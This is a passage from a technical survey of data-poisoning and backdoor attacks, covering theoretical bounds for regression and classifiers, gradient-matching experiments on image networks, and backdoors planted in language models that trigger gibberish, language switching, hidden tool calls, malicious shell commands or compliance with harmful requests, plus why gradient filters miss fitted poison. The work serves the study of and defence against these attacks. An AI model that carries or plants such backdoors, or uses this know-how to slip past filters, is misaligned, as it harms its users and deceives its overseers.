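Diakonikolas and colleagues build this condition into their theorem on linear regression, which has two cases. In the first, the inputs are scaled so that their average square is at most 1 in every direction, and it must also be at least a constant times √ε. The theorem then bounds the distance between the fitted parameters and w*. In the second, the user knows only a limit on the length of w*, and the theorem bounds the loss but not the distance. With ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01. The rare word's average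 square is 0.0001, so it falls outside the first case. Ignoring constants, a word would have to appear in about 1% of inputs for the theorem to limit how far an attacker who controls 0.01% of the data could move its weight.

A developer can force strong convexity by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. In the rare-word example, a penalty of ½ × 0.01 × ‖w‖² reduces the effect of the attack from 10 to about 0.2 if the word has no real effect on the label. But the penalty protects predictions about the word mostly by making the model ignore it, so if the word does have a real effect, the model learns only about 1% of that effect (0.0001/0.0101).

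Classification can be protected in a different way. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody consider linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs distributed evenly over a d-dimensional sphere and no errors in the clean labels. The learner picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. If the attacker replaces a fraction β of the data, the true classifier gets at most a fraction β of the corrupted training set wrong. The learner can pick another classifier only if it does at least as well on that set, so it gets at most a fraction 2β of the clean examples wrong.

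But a rival classifier that misclassifies x must tilt the boundary by at least θ, the angle between x and the true boundary, which makes it wrong on at least θ/π of the sphere. So x is safe if θ/π is greater than 2β plus a small allowance for sampling error. Here any classifier that is wrong about x is also wrong about many other inputs, and the average error limits how many.

This protection weakens in high dimensions because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies within an angle of order 1/√d of any given boundary. To keep about 99% of inputs safe, the proof requires β to be at most about 1/(502√d), which is 0.02% of the data in 100 dimensions and 0.002% in 10,000.

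Balcan and colleagues give a general condition for classifiers. They assume the true classifier belongs to a known class and consider every classifier in that class with low error on the data. If all of these give x the same label, a learner can guarantee that the label is correct. If they give different labels, an attacker can exploit the ambiguity, because each label is correct for some clean dataset that could have produced the corrupted data. The linear-regression formula has the same form. The parameters with excess loss at most η form an ellipsoid around w*, and a prediction's sign is safe if it is the same for every point in the ellipsoid.

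### Why large models rarely meet the condition

A large neural network usually has low-error settings that disagree about a given input, because it has enough parameters to fit its training data and also give either answer on one more example. In the dog-and-fish experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, where every attack succeeded, the retrained layer had 247 more weights than training examples, so the weights could move in at least 247 independent directions without changing the training loss.

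A neural network's loss is not strongly convex either, so we can't expect to recover the clean parameters w*, which may not even be unique. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, gives a distant set of parameters that computes exactly the same function.

Near a minimum where the network fits the data well, the leverage formula still holds approximately for squared loss, with x replaced by the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters and Σ by the second-moment matrix of those gradients. If that matrix is invertible, the average leverage again equals the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters and an excess loss of 0.005, the formula allows a root-mean-square change of 100 in the predictions, which does not restrict a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. This is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that an attacker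 can move typical predictions that far. The predictions of real networks may depend on one another more than the parameter count suggests, but a bound on the average loss does not establish that they do.

The available experiments suggest that good average performance is a poor sign of safety. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network against targeted poisoning on real data. They found that models with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable than simpler ones, and that two common forms of regularisation, dropout and an L2 penalty, did not help. They suggest that complex models partly memorise their training data, which makes it easier to change the prediction at one point, but they did not test this explanation separately.

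## Why can a model learn a backdoor without losing clean accuracy?

A model can have parameters that affect its answers on triggered inputs but not on clean ones. Poison that changes only those parameters leaves the clean loss unchanged. In the simplest case, a linear classifier has a feature that is zero in all the clean data, and a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor.

### One poisoned example in an unused direction

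Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, analyse a support vector machine that chooses its weight vector f to minimise

½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y(f·x)).

The sum runs over the training examples, whose labels y are +1 or −1. Each term is a hinge loss, which is zero if the score f·x has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. The term ½‖f‖² penalises large weights, and C sets the importance of the hinge losses relative to that penalty.

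Suppose the classifier is a spam filter, +1 means "not spam", and a certain word appears in no honest email. Let u be the direction of that word's feature, so that u·x = 0 for every clean input. The attacker adds one email with the label +1 that contains nothing but the word, repeated r times. As a vector, this email is ru. Now split the weights into f = g + au, where a is the weight on the word and g holds the weights on all other features. The quantity to minimise becomes

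[½‖g‖² + C · Σ over clean examples of max(0, 1 − y(g·x))] + [½a² + C · max(0, 1 − ar)].

The first bracket is the objective for training without the poison, so minimizing it gives the same g as clean data would. The second bracket depends only on a. While ar is below 1, its slope is a − Cr, so it falls until a reaches Cr. Once ar reaches 1, the hinge loss is zero and only the penalty is left, so the bracket rises with a. The learned weight a is therefore the smaller of Cr and 1/r. If r is at least 1/√C, the weight is 1/r and the poisoned email scores exactly 1.

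Each occurrence of the word now adds 1/r to an email's score. With C = 1 and r = 1, a spam email that used to score −3 gets past the filter if the spammer includes the word four times. The scores of honest emails stay the same, because f·x = g·x whenever u·x = 0.

Peinemann and colleagues prove that if every clean input is zero along the direction of the poison, the optimal linear classifiers with and without the poison agree on every clean input. They prove the same for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. To check this, they added a feature to real datasets and set it to zero in every clean example. On 100 random test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions matched to two decimal places.

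The clean hinge loss does not depend on a, so its gradient along u is zero for every a. Any bound on the clean loss or its gradient that holds for the clean filter therefore also holds for the backdoored one. A tighter bound would not help, because even a proof that the excess clean loss is zero would allow any weight on the word. In the leverage formulas, an input that contains the word has infinite leverage.

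If the penalty counts as part of the loss, the gradient is not exactly zero. Dividing the whole objective by Cn, to get an average over n examples, gives a gradient of 1/(Crn) along u. For C = r = 1 and n = 100,000, this gradient is 0.00001. Sever's guarantee for one poisoned example in 100,000 allows a larger gradient, about 0.003 when σ = 1, ignoring constants.

### When the attacker does not know an unused direction

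Peinemann and colleagues also prove that a random direction works if the poisoned example is long enough. The attacker needs to know the number of examples n, the constant C, the learning algorithm, a limit R on the length of clean inputs and a limit B on the size of the model's scores, but doesn't need to know any of the clean examples. Earlier proofs that one example suffices assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set or the exact clean distribution.

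In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed set of inputs. Suppose the cosine of the angle between the poison and each clean input is smaller than τ in size. If the optimal classifier gave the poison a score below 1, the slope of the objective along the poison would be less than

1 + CnτRr − Cr².

The middle term is the most that n clean examples could contribute if they all pulled against the poison. It grows in proportion to r, while the poison's own contribution, Cr², grows with the square. For a large enough r the slope is negative, which is impossible at an optimum. The poison must therefore score at least 1 if

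r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

For τ = 0 this reduces to the earlier threshold of 1/√C. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B copies of the poison vector to an input. This raises the score by at least B, which is enough to make any clean input's score nonnegative.

For 1,000 images of 784 pixels and a 1% chance of failure, the required length is about 160 times that of the longest clean image. The proof is pessimistic because real examples do not all push the model in the same direction. In experiments on seven datasets, a single example was enough to plant a working backdoor. On three of them, including CIFAR-10 and a set of spam emails, that example was no longer than the longest clean input, though the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times that length. Clean accuracy sometimes dropped modestly. The theorem on unused directions does not rule this out, because clean data vary a little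 along a random direction.

### Would a filter remove the example?

Peinemann and colleagues do not analyze detection. A filter that checks input length would easily find an example 160 times longer than the rest, but the poison in an unused direction can be short. With C = 1, it is an email containing one strange word. If a developer deleted every feature that appears in fewer than five training emails, the attacker would need five poisoned emails.

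Gradient filters have a different weakness, because they examine the data after the model has fitted it. Consider linear regression with the loss ½(f·x − y)², and let the poison be ru with the label B. Setting the slope of ½a² + ½C(ar − B)² to zero gives

a = CBr/(1 + Cr²).

The size of the model's error on the poison is then B/(1 + Cr²), and the length of the poison's gradient is Br/(1 + Cr²). The gradient's length never exceeds B/(2√C), however long the poison is, because the model fits a very long example with almost no error. For B = C = 1, the gradient's length is at most 0.5, and one such example in 100,000 adds at most 0.0000025 to the variance.

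With the hinge loss, the gradient of an example that still has a positive loss has the same length as the example's input. But if that length is r, one example in 100,000 adds only r²/100,000 to the variance along u, so r must be about 1,100σ for this contribution to exceed Sever's threshold of 12σ².

A filter that does remove the poison stops the attack, but the average-loss guarantee does not require it to.

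### Neural networks

Peinemann and colleagues extend the one-example attack to ReLU networks, in which each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero. Their theorem requires

- a network without bias terms, which are constants that many networks add in each layer
- training on squared error by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps
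- very wide layers, with random initial weights that move only a limited distance during training.

The proof tracks the lengths of inputs and the angles between them from layer to layer. A ReLU layer maps perpendicular inputs to outputs with a cosine similarity of about 0.32, so poison that starts nearly perpendicular to the clean data does not stay that way. If the poison is long enough to make up for this, its score eventually rises above any chosen level below 1.

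The trigger relies on a property of networks without bias terms, which is that multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. For an input x and a poisoned example x_p, this gives

f(x + αx_p) = α · f(x_p + x/α).

When α is large, x/α is tiny, so the network's output is close to a multiple of its output on the poison alone. The poison overwhelms the clean input, so it is a cruder trigger than a small sticker on a road sign.

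The result on clean accuracy is also weaker for networks than for linear models. Peinemann and colleagues show that the clean risk, which measures the average gap between the model's predictions and the best possible ones, is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the risk on the poisoned distribution. For n = 50,000 the factor is 1.00002. A network that learns the poisoned distribution well must therefore do well on clean data, but the bound does not guarantee that training will produce such a network. Training did produce such networks in their experiments with three and five hidden layers, and the backdoor worked on every triggered test input.

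### Spare capacity

An unused feature is one kind of spare capacity. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define a general measure of it. They assume that the learner's class of classifiers includes a classifier h* that labels every input correctly, and that adding the trigger does not change an input's true label. For example, a spam email is still spam after a strange word is added to it.

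The *memorization capacity* of the problem is the largest number of non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs that the learner could label at will without affecting clean data. More precisely, for every way of assigning one label to each set, the class must contain a classifier that

- gives all the inputs in each set the assigned label, and
- agrees with h* on a random clean input with probability 1.

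The capacity is at most the VC dimension because, given one input from each set, the class can label those inputs in every possible way.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the inputs carrying some permitted trigger form such a set. When they do, some classifier gets every clean example right and gives the attacker's answer on every triggered one. The learner searches for a classifier with no training errors, so it finds this one or another that fits both kinds of example. With enough examples of each kind, any classifier that fits them all will, with high probability, also do well on new clean inputs and give the attacker's answer on nearly all new triggered ones.

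For the converse, suppose that triggered inputs occur in clean data with positive probability. A model that misclassifies nearly all of them has a clean error of nearly that probability, so the attacker cannot make the clean error as small as a successful attack requires. If triggered inputs have probability zero and the attack still works, they form a set that the learner can label either way, so the capacity is not zero.

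The number of poisoned examples in this theorem is of order (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε_adv, where δ is the chance of failure and ε_adv is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail. This number does not depend on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned fraction can be as small as the attacker likes if the dataset is large enough. But for a linear classifier with 5,116 features and a 1% failure rate, it is about 500,000, ignoring constants. Peinemann and colleagues need only one poisoned example because they analyse a specific learner, whose penalty on large weights determines which classifier it chooses, and because their attacker can make the trigger as strong as necessary. Manoj and Blum's result covers any learner that fits the training data perfectly.

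In one of their examples, clean inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Linear classifiers then have a capacity of at least d − k, and an attacker can plant that many backdoors at once. Capacity can also exist when the clean data cover the whole input space. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes s times across that range, and the learner can use classifiers with up to d label changes. Flipping the label of a single number takes two extra changes, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. Any single number has probability zero, so these flips don't reduce accuracy on clean data.

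Some problems have no spare capacity. In the simplest, the class contains only one classifier, so poison cannot change the result. A more useful example is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, with clean inputs that fill a convex region, so that every small ball in the region has positive probability. Manoj and Blum exclude points exactly on the true boundary because their label would be ambiguous. As with the inputs on a sphere in the previous section, a classifier can change its answer on any other input only by tilting the boundary, which also makes it misclassify some clean data.

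A limit on the size of the weights can have a similar effect. Suppose every clean input lies at least γ from the true boundary and the trigger moves an input by at most γ. Training requires scores of at least 1 in absolute value and a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. If a clean input must score −1 or below and its triggered copy +1 or above, the score has to change by at least 2 over a distance of at most γ, which takes a weight vector of length at least 2/γ. The learner therefore cannot perfectly fit a training set that contains enough poison, and the remaining errors show that something is wrong. This works only if clean data can be fitted perfectly and the attacker respects the limit on the trigger.

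Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that add no error on clean data. If a backdoor's trigger is a word that appears in one honest email out of 10,000, the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Manoj and Blum's impossibility proof applies when the permitted clean error is smaller than this, but real developers usually tolerate much more.

### When clean and triggered inputs overlap

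Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study the more common situation in which clean data vary in every direction, but more in some than in others. Their attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds a fixed trigger vector to it and changes its label to the target. The model predicts the probability of a label, and its risk is the average gap between its prediction and the correct one. For triggered inputs, the "correct" prediction is the attacker's. If the gap is measured as an absolute difference, their upper bounds are

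clean risk ≤ (q + h)/(1 − ρ) and backdoor risk ≤ (q + h)/ρ.

The term q is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it was trained on, measured against the best possible predictions for that mixture. It usually shrinks as the dataset grows. The other term, h, measures how far clean data spread in the direction of the trigger. For each class, consider the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the class centre along that direction; h is the higher of these probabilities. The bounds require the trigger to be long enough relative to the distance between the class centres, unless it is perpendicular to the line between them.

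When ρ is small, changing it affects the backdoor bound much more than the clean bound because of their denominators. If q + h is 0.001 and ρ is 5%, the clean risk is at most 0.00105 and the backdoor risk is at most 0.02. If ρ is 0.1%, the clean bound is almost the same, but the backdoor bound is 1, which is uninformative because the risk can't exceed 1. An average-loss guarantee protects small groups poorly because a small group can have a high loss without raising the average much. The backdoor bound is weak at small ρ for the same reason, which makes it harder to prove that an attack succeeds.

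More data does not remove the overlap. Wang and colleagues also prove that if clean inputs remain fairly common near the triggered ones, the clean risk stays above a lower bound that rises with ρ. The same input in that region can be clean with one label or triggered with another, and no model can predict both labels for it.

For a given trigger length s, the attacker therefore does best in the direction in which clean data thin out fastest. If each class follows a bell curve, that is the direction with the smallest variance, v, and the overlap h shrinks roughly like exp(−s²/(32v)). If the clean risk of an unpoisoned model shrinks like n^(−γ), for a constant γ, the overlap shrinks at least as fast once s² is at least 32vγ ln n. For n = 100,000 and γ = ½, this gives a trigger length of about 14 when v = 1 and about 1.4 when v = 0.01. Wang and colleagues prove that s² of order ln n is also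 necessary when ρ is fixed. The required length approaches zero as v does, and in an unused direction, where v = 0, a trigger of any length succeeds.

The definition of "succeeds" here is loose, because it only requires both risks to be at most a constant multiple of the unpoisoned model's clean risk as n grows. Peinemann and colleagues object that the constant could be very large. Wang and colleagues also leave open when an attack can succeed as the poisoned share shrinks towards zero, a question the one-example theorems address.

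### How strong the trigger should be

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a stronger trigger raised both the backdoor's success rate and the model's clean accuracy. They put a 3×3-pixel patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and varied its pixel value on the 0–255 scale. As the value rose from 1 to 30, the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label rose from 51% to 99%, and clean accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. A strong patch lets the network treat poisoned images separately from clean ones, whereas a faint patch leaves them almost identical to clean images with different labels, so they act like ordinary label noise.

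Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, find a limit to this. They vary the trigger's strength in training but hold it fixed at test time, as when an attacker can only put a small sticker on a real sign. As the training trigger gets stronger, clean accuracy still rises, but attack success peaks and then falls. They prove this for linear models when each class has a bell-shaped distribution and the numbers of features and examples are of the same order of magnitude. They also observe it in an image network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

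The one-feature regression above behaves the same way. Its weight a = CBr/(1 + Cr²) is largest at r = 1/√C and shrinks for larger r, because a small weight then fits the label. If the attacker uses the same strength r at test time, the effect is ar, which keeps growing towards B. If the test trigger has a fixed size, the effect is proportional to a and declines once r exceeds 1/√C. Flynn and colleagues also confirm that the direction with the smallest variance is the most damaging.

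A trigger in directions with ordinary variance can still have almost no effect on clean accuracy if the poisoned share is small. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate the effect exactly for a model that combines a linear score with the square of one learned feature. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a trigger of strength α and relabels those examples. For any fixed α, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², because the first-order effect of π raises accuracy on one class by as much as it lowers it on the other.

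The trigger strength α must grow as the poisoned share π shrinks. In a purely linear model, poison changes the weights along the trigger in proportion to πα, so a triggered input shifts the score in proportion to πα². Keeping that shift constant requires α to grow like π^(−1/2). With the squared feature, the shift is proportional to πα⁴, so α only has to grow like π^(−1/4). An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the model with the squared feature.

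This calculation assumes that the learned feature aligns with the trigger as closely as possible. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature by gradient descent, it reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum alignment. They also compared neural networks with frozen internal features to networks that learned their features, using synthetic data and three image datasets. A weaker trigger was enough for the networks that learned their features, at every share of poisoned data tested.

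## How much do measured attacks change average scores?

When developers train without any defence, an attacker can often change one chosen prediction or plant a backdoor while barely changing average scores. An attack's success rate depends heavily on which input the attacker targets and on the number of poisoned examples. For many backdoors, that number matters far more than the poisoned share of the training data.

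### Matching the attacker's gradient

The dog-and-fish attack had a 100% success rate only when the victim retrained a single layer, because it relied on the network's internal representation staying the same. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) attacked image networks that the victim trains from random starting parameters, so every layer changes.

The easiest way to get a target image misclassified would be to put it in the training data with the wrong label. Its gradient would then push the parameters towards the wrong answer. Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot do this, because a person checks the labels. Instead, the attacker takes some training images that really belong to the desired class and alters their pixels slightly. The attacker chooses the alterations Δᵢ so that the combined gradient of these images,

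Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ),

points in nearly the same direction as ∇ℓ(x_target, y_wrong), the gradient of the mislabelled target. A training step that lowers the loss on the altered images then also tends to lower the loss on the mislabelled target, even though the target is not in the training data.

The attacker computes these gradients on a network already trained on clean data, and measures the match by the cosine of the angle between them. The match might not carry over to the victim's network, whose parameters will be different. Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss on the mislabelled target falls at every step if the steps are small enough and the victim's overall training gradient has a positive cosine with the gradient of that loss. They found that this cosine stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but turned negative after an early phase when the data was clean.

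The attack in the main CIFAR-10 test altered 1% of the training images, or 500 out of 50,000, by at most 16 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. It succeeded about 90% of the time, over ten random targets and eight newly trained networks per target. Clean accuracy was 92.08% with the poison and 92.22% without it, a difference of 14 test images in 10,000. The standard error of the unpoisoned figure alone was 0.11 points. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 steps succeeded 80% of the time.

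These rates depend on the set-up. Random shifts and flips, which developers commonly apply to images during training, cut the attack's success to 32.5% until Geiping and colleagues simulated them while making the poison. On a benchmark of 100 fixed cases with a pixel limit of 8, the basic attack succeeded 45% of the time against the type of network used to create the poison and 8% against another type, VGG11. The attack also works poorly with many targets. With 16 targets and 4% of the images altered, it succeeded on 18% of the targets, or about three. Three extra errors lower CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

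### Easy and hard targets

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu and colleagues object to averaging over random targets and show how to predict from clean training alone which targets are hard to poison.

Xu and colleagues trained several models on clean data and recorded the label that each model gave an image throughout training. The share of these labels that are correct is the image's *ergodic prediction accuracy*, or EPA. An image that the models classify correctly from early in training onward has an EPA close to 1. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. They used gradient matching to attack each image, targeting each of the nine wrong labels with eight random initialisations, for a total of 72,000 attacks.

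For aeroplanes, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on high-EPA images and 94% of the time on low-EPA images. For three car images with EPAs of 0.999, 0.68 and 0.03, the attacks succeeded 22%, 90% and 99% of the time, respectively.

A model's confidence at the end of training is a poor substitute for EPA in predicting attack success. In one comparison, clean models averaged more than 99.8% confidence in the right label for each of two groups of aeroplanes. But attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.996, and about 90% of the time on the group with an average of 0.925.

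The gap is widest when the attacker has little poison. The table gives success rates for pictures of dogs, which are generally easy to poison.

| Share of training images altered | High-EPA targets | Low-EPA targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

Hard targets remain difficult to attack even with more poison. In another test, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased success on ten high-EPA images only from 64% to 73%. For ten low-EPA images, success was already 70% with a share of 0.1%, or 50 poisoned images.

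Some of the gap between easy and hard targets is unrelated to poison, because clean models often misclassify low-EPA images. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairings of a target with a wrong label, a clean model already gave that label, so an attack would have seemed to succeed without doing anything. The transfer-learning experiments, which start from a pretrained network, avoid this problem by including only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training, and the gap was still large. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded on 95% of low-EPA targets and 50% of high-EPA ones. Feature collision, the method behind the dog-and-fish experiment, succeeded on 28% and 1%, far below the 100% that Shafahi and colleagues achieved with their two classes.

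EPA works best for separating extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, it correlated with the success of gradient matching at only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.51. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with only 500 training images each, EPA failed as a predictor. The lowest-EPA images were the hardest to poison in three comparisons out of four. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had not learned this dataset well enough for their predictions during training to be informative.

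An attack's success rate also depends on which label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues compare labels by *poisoning distance*, which is how far the clean parameters must move, in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on the mislabelled target, before the model gives the wrong label. For birds, the label with the highest success rate (84%) had an average distance of 0.097, and the one with the lowest (60%) had 0.114. Horses were an exception, with the larger distance for the easier label. Computing the distances for all nine labels takes 1.3 seconds per image, whereas training a single model on poisoned data can take more than an hour and a half.

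These results are good evidence that targeted poisoning is less reliable than the usual averages suggest, at least for an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified. An attacker with many acceptable targets can also calculate EPA and pick an easy one. Even a high EPA does not guarantee safety, since nearly half the attacks on the high-EPA aeroplanes succeeded. A successful attack adds only one error whether the target is easy or hard, so the target's difficulty does not affect how visible the attack is.

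### Backdoors in language models

For a language model, the average score is usually a benchmark result or the *perplexity*, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Souly and colleagues, who planted backdoors with 250 documents, pretrained 72 models for their main experiments. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words), to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

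Larger models received proportionally more training text, so the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. The attack worked about equally well on both. By the end of training, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

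Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherently. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. On eight standard benchmarks, three of its scores were lower than the clean model's, none by more than one percentage point, and four were higher.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German on more than 80% of triggered prompts, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to these results, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed by only about five, but they warn that other formulas could fit the data just as well.

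Fine-tuning can lower clean performance even without poison, so an attack's effect has to be measured against a model fine-tuned on unpoisoned data. A version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 95% on 100 easy science questions before fine-tuning, 50% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples without poison, and 75% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. The drop from 95% to 75% is therefore not evidence that the poison reduced the score.

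Other experiments also suggest that a backdoor requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to teach a four-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly succeeded. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at around 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor that makes Llama models comply with harmful requests, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

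The number of poisoned documents needed varies widely with the behaviour the attacker wants. For the command-line agents of Hu and colleagues, 0.1% of the text amounted to about 500,000 poisoned documents. Their largest model produced the malicious command for 92.7% of requests that mentioned the trigger path, given 32 attempts at each. Poisoned models of that size had an average benchmark score of 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. A different trigger, a rare string of characters hidden in the material the agent reads, was much less effective. It succeeded on 20.0% of requests in a single run with 0.1% poison, and on 1.4% with 2,500 documents, which is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, this experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their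 share.

Backdoors can also weaken with further training. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. The agent backdoors, however, survived all the clean training that followed pretraining.

### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data makes the attack succeed, although it should make no difference if the number of poisoned examples is what matters.

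They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Longer training alone does not explain this, because the same number of training steps on only the poisoned lists produced no German. Even with twenty times as many poisoned lists, a model trained without clean ones answered in German at most 4% of the time.

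Oddly, number lists can transmit a preference for German, but only between models that share the same starting parameters. Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect without this channel in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them 7, and added correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After fine-tuning on these data, the classifier classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%, while at most 0.3% of the same digits without the patch were classified as 7.

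Their explanation is that the poisoned data alone are ambiguous. The task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model can associate German with either. It tends to associate German with the task, because the task is the more prominent feature and this association needs a smaller change in the parameters. Ordinary questions do not involve number lists, so no German appears in the answers. Clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only feature that predicts German.

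Clarke and colleagues express this as a linear regression with two features and a penalty on changes from the original model. The share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the penalties on the task and the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples transmit 3% of the trait on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. However much clean data a developer adds, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), here 77%, so the number of poisoned examples sets the ceiling.

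The effect has limits. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German. Adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once there was less than one poisoned example per training batch on average. Most of the experiments also involved fine-tuning two small language models. Still, with the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest (58.7%) when 30% of the lists were poisoned and absent when all of them were, so a developer cannot rely on testing a suspicious batch of data by training on that batch alone.

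### A fixed number is a shrinking fraction

Suppose an attack needs k poisoned examples, however large the dataset is. In a dataset of n examples, the poisoned fraction is ε = k/n, which tends to zero as n grows. Any bound on average damage that is proportional to ε or √ε also tends to zero.

The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo used 90 poisoned examples, which are 9% of a dataset of 1,000 but 0.09% of a dataset of 100,000. Going from the smaller dataset to the larger makes a gradient bound of order σ√ε ten times tighter and a loss bound of order ε a hundred times tighter. Nobody has proved such bounds for that model, but if they held, they would tighten as clean examples were added, even though the attack kept working.

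The actual damage to the clean loss can shrink even faster than the bounds as ε falls. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that if the loss is smooth with a well-defined minimum and the poison is drawn from a fixed distribution, the poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it generally rises only in proportion to ε². The worst-case bounds are looser because they also cover attackers who make each example more extreme as ε falls.

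Halder and colleagues also pretrained language models on randomly corrupted text, at higher corruption rates than backdoor attacks use. The relative increase in clean perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the corruption rate. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, so the simple theory does not fully describe real training. But for any positive exponent, the increase approaches zero as ε does.

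The linear examples from earlier sections suggest when a fixed number of poisoned examples will be enough, even as the dataset grows. If a word never appears in honest email, honest messages don't affect its weight in the spam filter, so adding more of them does not counteract the poison. For the word that appears in one input out of 10,000, the attacker needs to poison a constant fraction of the dataset. In the dataset of 100,000, ten poisoned examples were set against about ten honest ones containing the word. With a million honest examples, about 100 would contain it, and the attacker would need 100 poisoned ones to move the prediction as far. The same reasoning applies to subpopulation attacks, whose targets occur naturally in clean data.

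It is less clear whether the success of gradient matching depends more on the number of altered images or on their fraction of the training set. Geiping and colleagues altered 500 images in CIFAR-10 and roughly 600 in ImageNet, a dataset more than 20 times larger, and had similar success rates. This is at most a hint that the number matters more, because the networks, images and pixel limits also differed.

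## Do gradient filters and robust averaging stop these attacks in practice?

Gradient filters and robust averages stop some targeted attacks and backdoors and have no effect on others. Tests of the same method can give opposite results. One important factor is whether a filter examines the gradients before or after the model has learned the poison.

### Why fitted poison is hard to find

In logistic regression, the loss on an example with features x and label 1 is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. The gradient is −(1 − p)x. At the start of training, p is about 0.5, so the gradient is about half as long as x. Once the model has fitted the example and p is 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth as long as x. Sever scores examples by squared distance from the average gradient, so if that average is close to zero, a poisoned example's score falls by a factor of about 2,500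 as the model learns it.

The last layer of a neural network classifier behaves the same way. A large network can usually fit all of its training examples, including those with wrong labels. By the end of training, both clean and poisoned examples may have gradients close to zero, so a filter that examines only the finished model would find little difference between them.

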